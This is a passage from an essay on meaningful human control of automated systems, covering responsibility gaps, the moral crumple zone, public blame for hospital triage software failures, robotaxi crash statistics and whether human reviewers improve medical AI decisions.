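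It is better to report the parts separately than to combine them into a single number. A hospital whose staff misunderstand the software needs training, while one whose staff understand it but have no time to intervene needs more staff or a different design. A good test could show that one design gives people more control than another, but it would not settle how much control is enough. Hospitals could test the software without waiting for a crisis by running a simulation like Abma and colleagues' before deciding whether to buy it.

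## What control is meant to secure: responsibility and its gaps

If these tests show that a hospital's nurses do not understand its triage software, one problem is that the nurses will make mistakes. But people who call for meaningful human control are usually concerned about another problem, that nobody may be responsible if the software sends a patient home and the patient dies.

The argument has five steps:

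1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it, and knew or should have known enough about it.
2. Some automated systems leave nobody with that much control and knowledge.
3. These systems will therefore cause harms for which nobody is responsible.
4. Such harms ought to have somebody who is responsible for them.
5. People should therefore design the systems so that somebody keeps enough control and knowledge.

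In 2004, Matthias made the first three steps of this argument and called on society to address the gap in its moral practice and laws. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven added the demand about design.

The fourth step needs defending, because harms without a responsible person are nothing new. In one of Matthias's examples, a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society shares the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does with other accidents.

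Matthias then supposes that the vehicle steers itself, using pictures of the ground it has already crossed and a record of how difficult each stretch was. If it now falls into a hole, the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the mistake came from what the vehicle learned on Mars. A machine that learns by trial and error while in use has to be allowed some errors, so its maker cannot promise to remove them all. Matthias thinks it unrealistic to give up such machines, because simpler programs could not do the same work.

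In a footnote, Matthias also discussed a lift that learns from passengers' habits and strands an executive on the 34th floor. He held that the manufacturer is not responsible for that particular mistake, but conceded that it might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He set this aside as a different point, but several of his critics have based their arguments on it.

### Four gaps

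Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, complain that this debate treats responsibility as one thing. They distinguish four kinds, each of which can go missing separately. The cases below are invented:

- **Culpability gap:** nobody can fairly be blamed for a wrong. A carmaker updates its braking software in the same week that a supplier updates the cameras. Each company tests its own part properly, but the combination makes the car brake too late for a child on a scooter. Both companies have an excuse, and so does the driver.
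- **Moral accountability gap:** people cannot explain to each other what they did and why. A doctor sends a man home because software rated his chest pain as low-risk. He has a heart attack that night and later asks her why she let him go. All she can tell him is the score.
- **Public accountability gap:** officials cannot explain a decision to the public. A public hospital uses a company's software to order its waiting list for hip operations. The city council asks why patients from one district wait longer. The managers refer the council to the company, which replies that its method is a trade secret.
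- **Active responsibility gap:** people who build or use a system do not see that they have a duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unwilling to carry it out. A manager at a carmaker sincerely believes that her job is to make driving comfortable and that watching the road is the driver's problem. One of her engineers disagrees but has no time to work on it.

Machines that learn are only one cause of culpability gaps. Large organisations produced them long before AI, when many people each contributed a little to a bad outcome, which political theorists call "the problem of many hands". None of the four cases requires software that keeps learning while in use, so they cover far more than the machines Matthias had in mind.

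Because the causes differ, a remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. Showing how the software reached its scores would help the doctor answer her patient, but it would not have helped either company foresee the crash. Insurance would pay the child's family without changing the manager's view of her job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that fines do little to motivate a company that can easily afford them. Matthias now seems to agree, arguing in an interview with The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

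### Is anybody really missing?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the third step. As Danaher summarises the argument, if we can trace responsibility for the harm a machine causes to a person, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not the kind of thing that can be responsible, nobody fits the role and it is a mistake to demand that somebody fill it.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed argument. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which an artificial agent does something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. They argue that apparent examples do not meet this definition. Sometimes everyone has a valid excuse, and what happened was an accident for which blame is not fitting. In other cases somebody is indirectly to blame, like a drunk driver who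 could have prevented the crash while still sober.

In the scooter case, no blame goes unassigned. If a careful carmaker would have tested the brakes and cameras together, the people who skipped that test are to blame. If no reasonable test would have revealed the fault, the crash was an accident, however terrible, and nobody is to blame.

I find this persuasive about culpability, but it depends on knowing what a careful carmaker would have done, and people often disagree about that. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make this point in reply to the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who observe that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they argue that engineers and courts have long experience of what counts as reasonable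 care in building a bridge, and much less with AI. If engineers alone set the standard, they may honestly conclude that they did everything anyone could expect, while the public and the courts disagree.

Others question the first step. *Find the Gap* points out that people routinely lack full knowledge and control of what they do, and that we hold each other responsible anyway. On this view, responsibility is a flexible set of social practices, justified partly because they train people to become more responsible. Blaming the carmaker's staff might then make sense even if their control was incomplete, because it would teach them to test the parts together. This is a good reason to criticise them and demand changes, but a weaker reason to punish them, since punishing people for what they could not have prevented is unfair even if others learn from it.

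Kiener (2025) argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people rather than a responsibility gap. The case of the Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin fits this argument. But even when many people are responsible, no one outside the company may be able to find out who did what.

### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

If blame is not missing, something else must explain why these systems are worrying. In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue that the explanation is risk. On their view, a machine should pose no more risk than is morally acceptable, and one that poses more has a "control gap".

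Their later paper defines the gap more exactly. An agent has causal control over what it brings about, and moral control if it can also recognise moral reasons and act on them. A control gap arises when an agent exercises causal control but falls short of the moral control it should have, or at least imitate. The car in the scooter case has a great deal of causal control over whether the child lives, but it does not respond to the child's life as a moral reason.

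People have a duty to close such gaps until the risk is acceptable, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to do it:

- making the artificial agent a moral agent, which they think today's machines are not;
- providing meaningful human control;
- safety engineering;
- social control.

This changes the argument for human control. In the five steps, somebody needs control so that somebody can be responsible. Under the new proposal, people need to reduce danger, and human control is one way to do that. If better brakes and a separate lane made the car safe enough, nobody would have to supervise it.

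The proposal is useful in practice because a company can look for a control gap before anyone is hurt, whereas disputes about blame usually start afterwards. It also gives the manager who cares only about comfort a duty she cannot pass on to drivers. But it covers less than the four gaps do. Even if the hospital's waiting list might be perfectly safe, the council would still be entitled to know why one district waits longer. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, makes a similar distinction, denying that AI creates a culpability gap but accepting gaps in accountability and active responsibility.

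### What a doctor owes her patient

We may learn more about doctors than about AI from the debate in medicine. Giubilini (2025) argues in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* that we cannot tell whether software removes a doctor's responsibility until we know what that responsibility was.

Giubilini borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver still ought to apologise to the family and explain what happened. According to Kiener, somebody who opens a door and breaks a vase standing behind it owes no apology. Drivers have an obligation to guard against hitting people, but nobody has a general obligation to guard against breaking vases behind doors. A person is answerable, in this sense, for an outcome that they helped to cause and had an obligation to prevent, even if they are not to blame for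 it.

Doctors have a duty of care to their patients, so the doctor who sent the man home is answerable to him, whether or not she could have known that the score was wrong. She still has that duty when she uses software, but the software can leave her unable to fulfil it because she has no explanation to give. A hospital that buys such software should therefore make sure its doctors can tell patients something useful about how a decision came about.

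Blame is harder to assign. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who thinks a tumour may be malignant. Software that has a better record than he does reports with high confidence that it is benign. He has disagreed with the software several times before and been wrong, so he defers and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies.

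Lang and colleagues object to two views of his responsibility. The first is that he did nothing wrong because he followed the best available evidence. They say this assumes the accepted standard of care is morally good enough. The second is that he is fully to blame because he chose to defer. They find this strange because he reached the decision together with the software, and working jointly is normally a reason for a person to bear only part of the blame.

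They propose that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies each volunteer to take on some responsibility, although none of them is strictly to blame. This would give the family people to talk to and spread the burden more fairly. But the proposal depends on goodwill, and the parties have unequal reasons to offer it. For example, a conscientious radiologist may volunteer at once, while the programmers' company may say nothing on its lawyers' advice.

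### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues against the fourth step, the assumption that somebody ought to be responsible. He focuses on tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict, neither outweighs the other, and whoever decides must leave one unmet. His main example is the allocation of ventilators early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

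People facing a tragic choice can persuade themselves that it is not really tragic, make it and live with the consequences, or hand it to somebody else, who then bears the burden. Danaher thinks that handing the choice to a machine, which feels no distress, can spare everyone, provided that people do not then trace responsibility back to a human. Participants in the Dutch triage experiment reported the lowest moral load when the machine decided, which he could count as a benefit.

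The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a decision lose none of their responsibility for the outcome, even if they now share it with others. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget, they remain as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher compares the machine to an arbitrator. Two parties can be right to appoint an arbitrator without having to answer for the ruling, because the purpose of having one is to separate the decision to appoint from the ruling itself. He also thinks people deserve little blame for a tragic choice anyway, so they have little responsibility to lose.

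A hospital could also draw lots, as the Dutch plan did for patients who were still equal after every other step. Danaher accepts this when claims are equal, but prefers a machine when many considerations have different weights.

A more troubling objection is that companies could escape blame by calling an ordinary choice tragic. Danaher wants an open discussion before anyone delegates a tragic choice to a machine, and suggests that social insurance could compensate people for unexpected harm. He also says we should delegate only if we are confident the machine is reliable.

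These conditions limit how large a welcome gap can be. If two patients have equal claims to the last bed and the machine picks one, the other patient's family may have nobody to blame, and perhaps that is right. But if the machine misreads a blood test and passes over the patient with much better prospects, the choice is a mistake rather than a tragedy. The tracing condition still applies to whoever had to check that the machine was reliable enough for this work.

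### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how a person who works with an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having little control over it. This protects those who designed or own the system, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by folding in a crash. The wrong person is held responsible, which may make it look as if there is no responsibility gap.

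A demand for human control can produce this result if it requires only that somebody could have stepped in. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people blame a human more for an AI system's mistake if the human merely had the option of taking over. A carmaker that adds a manual mode to satisfy a regulator may therefore also increase the blame placed on the driver for the system's mistakes.

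TU Delft's *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) reports a similar result for partially automated cars. Participants mainly blamed the driver for a crash, even though they recognised that the driver had become less able to avoid it. Research cited by Calvert and colleagues found that drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds to regain control of an automated car. A driver at the slow end of that range has access to the controls and a legal duty, but no real chance of preventing a sudden crash.

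The same can happen in a hospital that makes a nurse confirm every triage decision. If she has ten seconds for each patient, her confirmation does little for the patients but exposes her to blame for every mistake. Software meant to help her supervise could make this worse. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't blame me* that wrong recommendations might undermine the reason for having human oversight.

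The tracing condition is meant to prevent this scapegoating by requiring a person who is able to do what others expect of them. A hospital cannot satisfy it by pointing to a nurse who had only ten seconds. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that tracing should prevent impunity as well as scapegoating, since it also stops everyone else from avoiding responsibility.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the tracking condition to widen the search for responsible people. After the Uber crash in Tempe, the criminal case concerned only the operator. But the car was on the road because Uber wanted to test unfinished software there, and because Arizona's authorities wanted to attract technology companies. They think the company and the authorities both bear some moral culpability, at least at first sight, and owe the victim's family and the public an explanation.

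This protection has a weak point because the original wording requires only that a person be "in a position to understand" the system. A hospital could give the nurse a manual and an hour's training, and then say that she met this requirement. To rule this out, an assessor would have to test what she can do in the time she has. Outsiders could also still blame her, even if the system is well designed.

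### Whom people blame when hospital software fails

*In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised conference abstract from 2026, describes experiments on this question. It reports results for 780 of the project's roughly 3,700 participants. They read short stories about a hospital that used an AI system called Astra for triage. Astra wrongly classified a patient, who died a preventable death. Participants then rated how responsible Astra was, as well as the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

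In the first experiment, 260 people read one of three versions, in which the nurse had to authorise each decision, could intervene when necessary, or had no part once the system was running. Ratings for Astra hardly differed. Whether the nurse authorised decisions or could only intervene made little difference to the ratings for her, the IT staff or the board, although lawyers and regulators pay a lot of attention to that distinction. Removing her altogether changed the ratings for all three, and hers by far the most.

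The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. When the system did not meet them, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but their ratings of the nurse and of Astra did not reliably change.

The researchers call the effect on the IT staff and the board pronounced, but it accounted for only about 2% and 3% of the relevant variation in the ratings. The two conditions were also either both met or both unmet, so the results do not show which of them mattered to people. In addition, the stories told participants whether the conditions were met, whereas after a real death the public would probably hear about the nurse long before it learned what the board knew about the software.

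Judgements like these can show how people are likely to respond to a system of rules. If a law assigned responsibility in a way that most people found arbitrary, they might not respect it, and jurors might resist it. The results suggest that the public would accept holding a hospital board responsible for poor design, but that good reasons to blame the board would not be enough to make people blame the nurse less.

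The experiments cannot show who deserves the blame, because a majority can be unfair. In the Delft study, people blamed drivers for crashes they knew the drivers were less able to avoid. If anything, this is a reason for hospitals to investigate before they blame anyone. An investigator could find out how long the nurse had, what the screen showed her and what training she had, and then ask the board the same kind of questions about its decision to buy the software.

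## Whether people should keep control when the machine decides better

An investigator who looks into the nurse's ten seconds per patient might also find that more patients would survive if she left the software alone. Requiring her to confirm every decision would then cost lives as well as exposing her to unfair blame. This is the most serious objection to meaningful human control:

1. For some tasks, a machine causes less death and injury when it decides alone than when people decide or can overrule it.
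2. Meaningful human control requires that people decide or can overrule it.
3. Requiring such control for these tasks therefore costs lives.
4. Nothing else that human control secures is worth those lives.
5. People should therefore not require it for these tasks.

Premise 1 contains two comparisons that are easy to confuse. A machine working alone may do better than people working without it, but worse than people and the machine working together.

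### Robotaxis and human drivers

Driving offers the best evidence that a machine can do better than people. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contacts, while people often don't report minor crashes. The researchers therefore read the incident descriptions and counted only the incidents that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

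Waymo publishes its own comparison, which ran to June 2026 and covers more than five times the distance:

| Source and type of crash | Driverless miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, police-reportable | 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, with injury | 50 million | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |
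| Waymo, with injury | 271 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (about 79–85%) |
| Waymo, with serious injury or death | 271 million | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (about 85–99%) |

One can calculate the intervals for Waymo's figures from its crash counts by treating the human rate as exact. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, but Teoh and colleagues found a similar reduction without that adjustment.

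The size of the benefit varies by place. In the independent study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had just two crashes. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference between Waymo and human drivers, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off.

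There is much less evidence on deaths. Human drivers in the independent study were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so we can conclude little from Waymo having none in 50 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately. Both comparisons also leave out freeways. Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the independent study, and the company says it still has only limited miles on them.

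The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. That average is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but beating it does not show that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a statement by an association of US highway safety officials, criticizes people for expecting automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting human drivers' safety record.

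That complaint is fair, and the figures are a strong argument against requiring a human driver, but they are much weaker evidence against human control in general. Waymo's cars are supported by engineers and remote agents and overseen by regulators, and neither comparison shows how the same cars would perform without those people. The agent who wrongly answered "No" about the school bus in Austin added an error, but that case doesn't show how many errors agents prevent.

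### Doctors, software and both together

Medical researchers have compared doctors alone, software alone, and the two together. The results suggest that adding a doctor does not necessarily make software safer.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) combines studies of people working with AI on many kinds of task. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, however, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The results varied widely between studies, perhaps because the person was better in some and the AI in others. In an earlier analysis, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises, combining the two improved results when the person was better and worsened them when the AI was.

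Recent medical trials mostly fit this pattern. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases. Those with conventional resources scored 75%. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion before forming their own scored 85%, those who saw it afterwards scored 82%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The difference between the AI alone and the clinicians who used it could be due to chance. Seeing the AI's opinion first also led to better final diagnoses and next steps, which counts against the proposal that doctors should always form their own view first.

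Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, asked 101 US physicians to write treatment plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than physicians without AI, but scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out GPT-5.4's good suggestions. Plans that combined their own with all of its suggestions would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it, so the physicians knew things that its suggestions lacked.

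The study's results are also a reason not to leave patients' care to the software alone. Following its advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, usually because the advice left out something important. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

Other evidence is less clear about whether AI decides better than doctors. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found no reliable difference between assisted physicians and the AI alone, but the results were compatible with either being much better. HealthDay's *AI achieves comparable melanoma diagnostics to dermatologists* (2026) reports that AI and dermatologists performed about equally well across 11 studies of patients with possible melanoma.

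People can also contribute without making the final decision. UCSF's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a study that used a fixed method to combine physicians' diagnoses with those of five language models on more than 2,000 written cases. The combined diagnoses were better than those of either group alone. Because the method was fixed, no doctor could discard a good suggestion she disagreed with.

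Written cases make the software look better than it would in practice, because somebody has already examined the patient and recorded the relevant facts. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports a study of breast screening in actual care, covering 31,301 women, in which software cleared low-risk mammograms by itself and two readers examined the rest with AI support. Compared with ordinary double reading, this cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. The study is good evidence that some scans do not need a human reader, but it does not show that software could read the suspicious ones alone, because people still read those.

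### When a reviewer reduces errors

Whether a reviewer helps depends on how many of the machine's errors she corrects and how many of its correct decisions she spoils. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that she corrects, and f the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is then

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

Review reduces the total number of errors only if

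e × c > (1 − e) × f.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of the machine's errors and overturns 5% of its correct decisions. For every 1,000 cases, the results are:

| Machine's errors | Errors she corrects | Errors she introduces | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 40 | 160 |
| 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 20 | 8 | 49 | 61 |

She is equally skilled in each row, but as the machine improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to spoil. Her review reduces total errors when the machine's error rate is above f ÷ (c + f), or about 11%, and increases them when it is below that.

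The published counts from Chanda and colleagues' study of 46 physicians imply that CORA, the skin-disease system, was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, while the physicians who saw its answers were wrong in 128. The physicians avoided 31 of CORA's errors but made 67 that it had not. If they had avoided and added errors at the same rates, their involvement would have reduced the total only if CORA had been wrong more than about 24% of the time, instead of 12.5%.

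This comparison is somewhat unfair to the physicians. The researchers used only questions for which CORA had found enough evidence, and the physicians could not look anything up elsewhere. In most of the 67 cases, the physicians had also started with a wrong answer and kept it. They had failed to take good advice rather than spoiled a decision through careless review, although the result for the patient is the same.

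Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. In the middle row of the table, the reviewer corrects 40 errors and introduces 45. If the errors she corrects are missed cancers and those she introduces are unnecessary scans, her review is worthwhile. In the bottom row, her review is worthwhile only if the errors she corrects are, on average, more than six times as harmful as those she introduces.

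A hospital can also choose which cases she reviews. Suppose the machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and 60 of them fall among 140 cases that it marks as uncertain. If she reviews only those 140, she corrects 24 errors and spoils 4 correct decisions, which leaves 80 errors, compared with 105 if she reviews everything and 100 if she reviews nothing. The screening study divided cases in a similar way. This approach fails when the machine makes errors in cases it marks as certain, because she never sees them.

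To use the formula, a hospital has to measure both c and f. Training doctors to be more suspicious could easily raise both, reducing automation bias but increasing the total number of mistakes.

### What would a better triage decision be?

In triage, a machine might predict better than a doctor who will survive, but that would not settle who should get the bed.

Suppose two patients arrive together, both need intensive care to survive, and only one bed is free. A 68-year-old has a 58% chance of surviving with the bed and could then expect to live another 15 years. A 35-year-old has a 50% chance and could expect another 45. If the hospital aims to save the most lives, it should give the bed to the older patient. If it aims to save the most years of life, it should choose the younger one, who would gain 22.5 years on average (0.5 × 45), compared with 8.7 for the older patient (0.58 × 15). If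 it aims to give both an equal chance, it should draw lots.

The law does not give a single answer either. The German statute that the Constitutional Court struck down counted only short-term survival, so it favoured the older patient. Under the Dutch plan, the difference in survival was too small to decide who got the bed. If the patients also had similar expected lengths of stay and neither was a health worker with priority, the bed would have gone to the patient from the younger generation.

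Even a machine with perfectly accurate percentages would not settle this disagreement, so premise 1 can apply to triage only after people have agreed on an aim. Some failures are bad on any of these views, such as misreading a blood test, leaving a bed empty by mistake, or letting patients deteriorate in a queue. A machine that avoided them would be better on every view. Nobody has shown such an improvement in a real crisis, and in the TNO simulation fewer patients survived when the machine decided alone than when it gave advice.

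### Do fewer deaths always come first?

Premise 4 is hard to reject when the facts are clear. A hospital that knows its reviewers cause five extra errors per 1,000 patients would struggle to justify keeping them to the patients those errors harm.

But medicine sometimes puts other aims ahead of reducing deaths. A patient may refuse an operation that would save her life. The Dutch plan would have let patients stay in intensive care even if a new arrival had a better chance of surviving. Such rules stop others from overriding a person's choices or sacrificing her interests. A human reviewer who makes care more dangerous, however, does not obviously protect anyone.

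So premise 4 is too strong as a general rule, but the objection needs only the weaker claim that anyone who requires a more dangerous arrangement owes the people at risk a reason they could accept. Defenders of human control have offered several.

### What human control can still offer

**Control need not mean intervention.** Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would reject premise 2, because a system can be designed to track human reasons. A robotaxi may therefore have fewer crashes and still be under meaningful human control if its makers understand it and can answer for it. People can then exercise control by removing the driver or the reviewer.

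This reply removes most of the conflict in driving, where the safest arrangement seems to have nobody at the wheel. It works less well when designers have not foreseen a reason, as with Waymo's construction zones. It also leaves a possible conflict with the tracing condition. Suppose one screening system finds seven cancers per 1,000 women and its developers know where it fails, while another finds eight but nobody can predict its mistakes. Insisting on the first would mean detecting one fewer cancer per 1,000 women. Careful testing might reveal enough about the second system's weaknesses to satisfy the condition, even if nobody could explain how it worked. If testing could not, the defender would have to admit that keeping control can make outcomes worse.

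**Someone must be able to answer to those harmed.** A pedestrian hit by an automated car can reasonably want an explanation, an apology and some assurance that the company will act, and a low crash rate provides none of these. The school-bus incidents in Austin show why accountability matters even before anyone is hurt. In December 2025, a police official from the city's school district said that Waymo had disagreed with the district's risk assessment and refused to stop operating, according to School Bus Fleet.

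The need for someone to answer for important decisions is a reason to keep records and name the people responsible. It does not justify having a person overrule the machine case by case, since a company can answer for a decision that no employee made at the time. Most of the people at risk would probably prefer a responsibility gap to a worse decision-maker if those were the only options.

**Patients' values differ.** Greater accuracy can therefore leave a choice open. In the screening study, the new arrangement found one more cancer for every 1,000 women but also called back seven more women for further tests (5.5% instead of 4.8%). One woman might gladly accept the extra risk of a false alarm while another might dread it, and neither would be making a medical mistake. The same is true of the singer who accepts a slightly higher risk of death to keep her voice.

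This is the strongest reply where treatments involve trade-offs. It is weak where the question is purely factual, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, because patients with different values all want the correct answer. It also supports control by the patient more than by the doctor. The singer's treatment would fit her values better if software chose it using her answers about her voice than if a surgeon chose it without asking her. In triage, patients' wishes conflict, so respecting each person's values doesn't determine who gets the bed.

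**People must be able to change the rules later.** Today's best system may follow a rule that people come to reject, and a single flaw can affect every car in a fleet. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year. A company can correct a whole fleet far faster than a city can retrain its drivers. But more incidents followed in January, so the power to change the software did not guarantee a fix.

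Waymo argues against waiting until automated cars are perfect, citing a RAND study that found releasing them earlier could prevent more harm, even if they were only slightly safer than human drivers. That argument is much more persuasive if somebody can detect the remaining faults and restrict the cars until engineers fix them. It is weaker for changes that are hard to undo. If a hospital let all its radiologists go because the software was better, it would have few people left who could notice if the software got worse.

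The ability to change the rules does not help a patient harmed under the current ones, and the people with that power may use it badly. It also matters who holds it. In Austin, the company could change the cars' behaviour and the state could restrict them, but the school district could only ask for changes. A triage rule expresses a choice about whose life to save, so leaving the power to change it with the software's supplier would be hard to defend, however accurate the software's predictions were.
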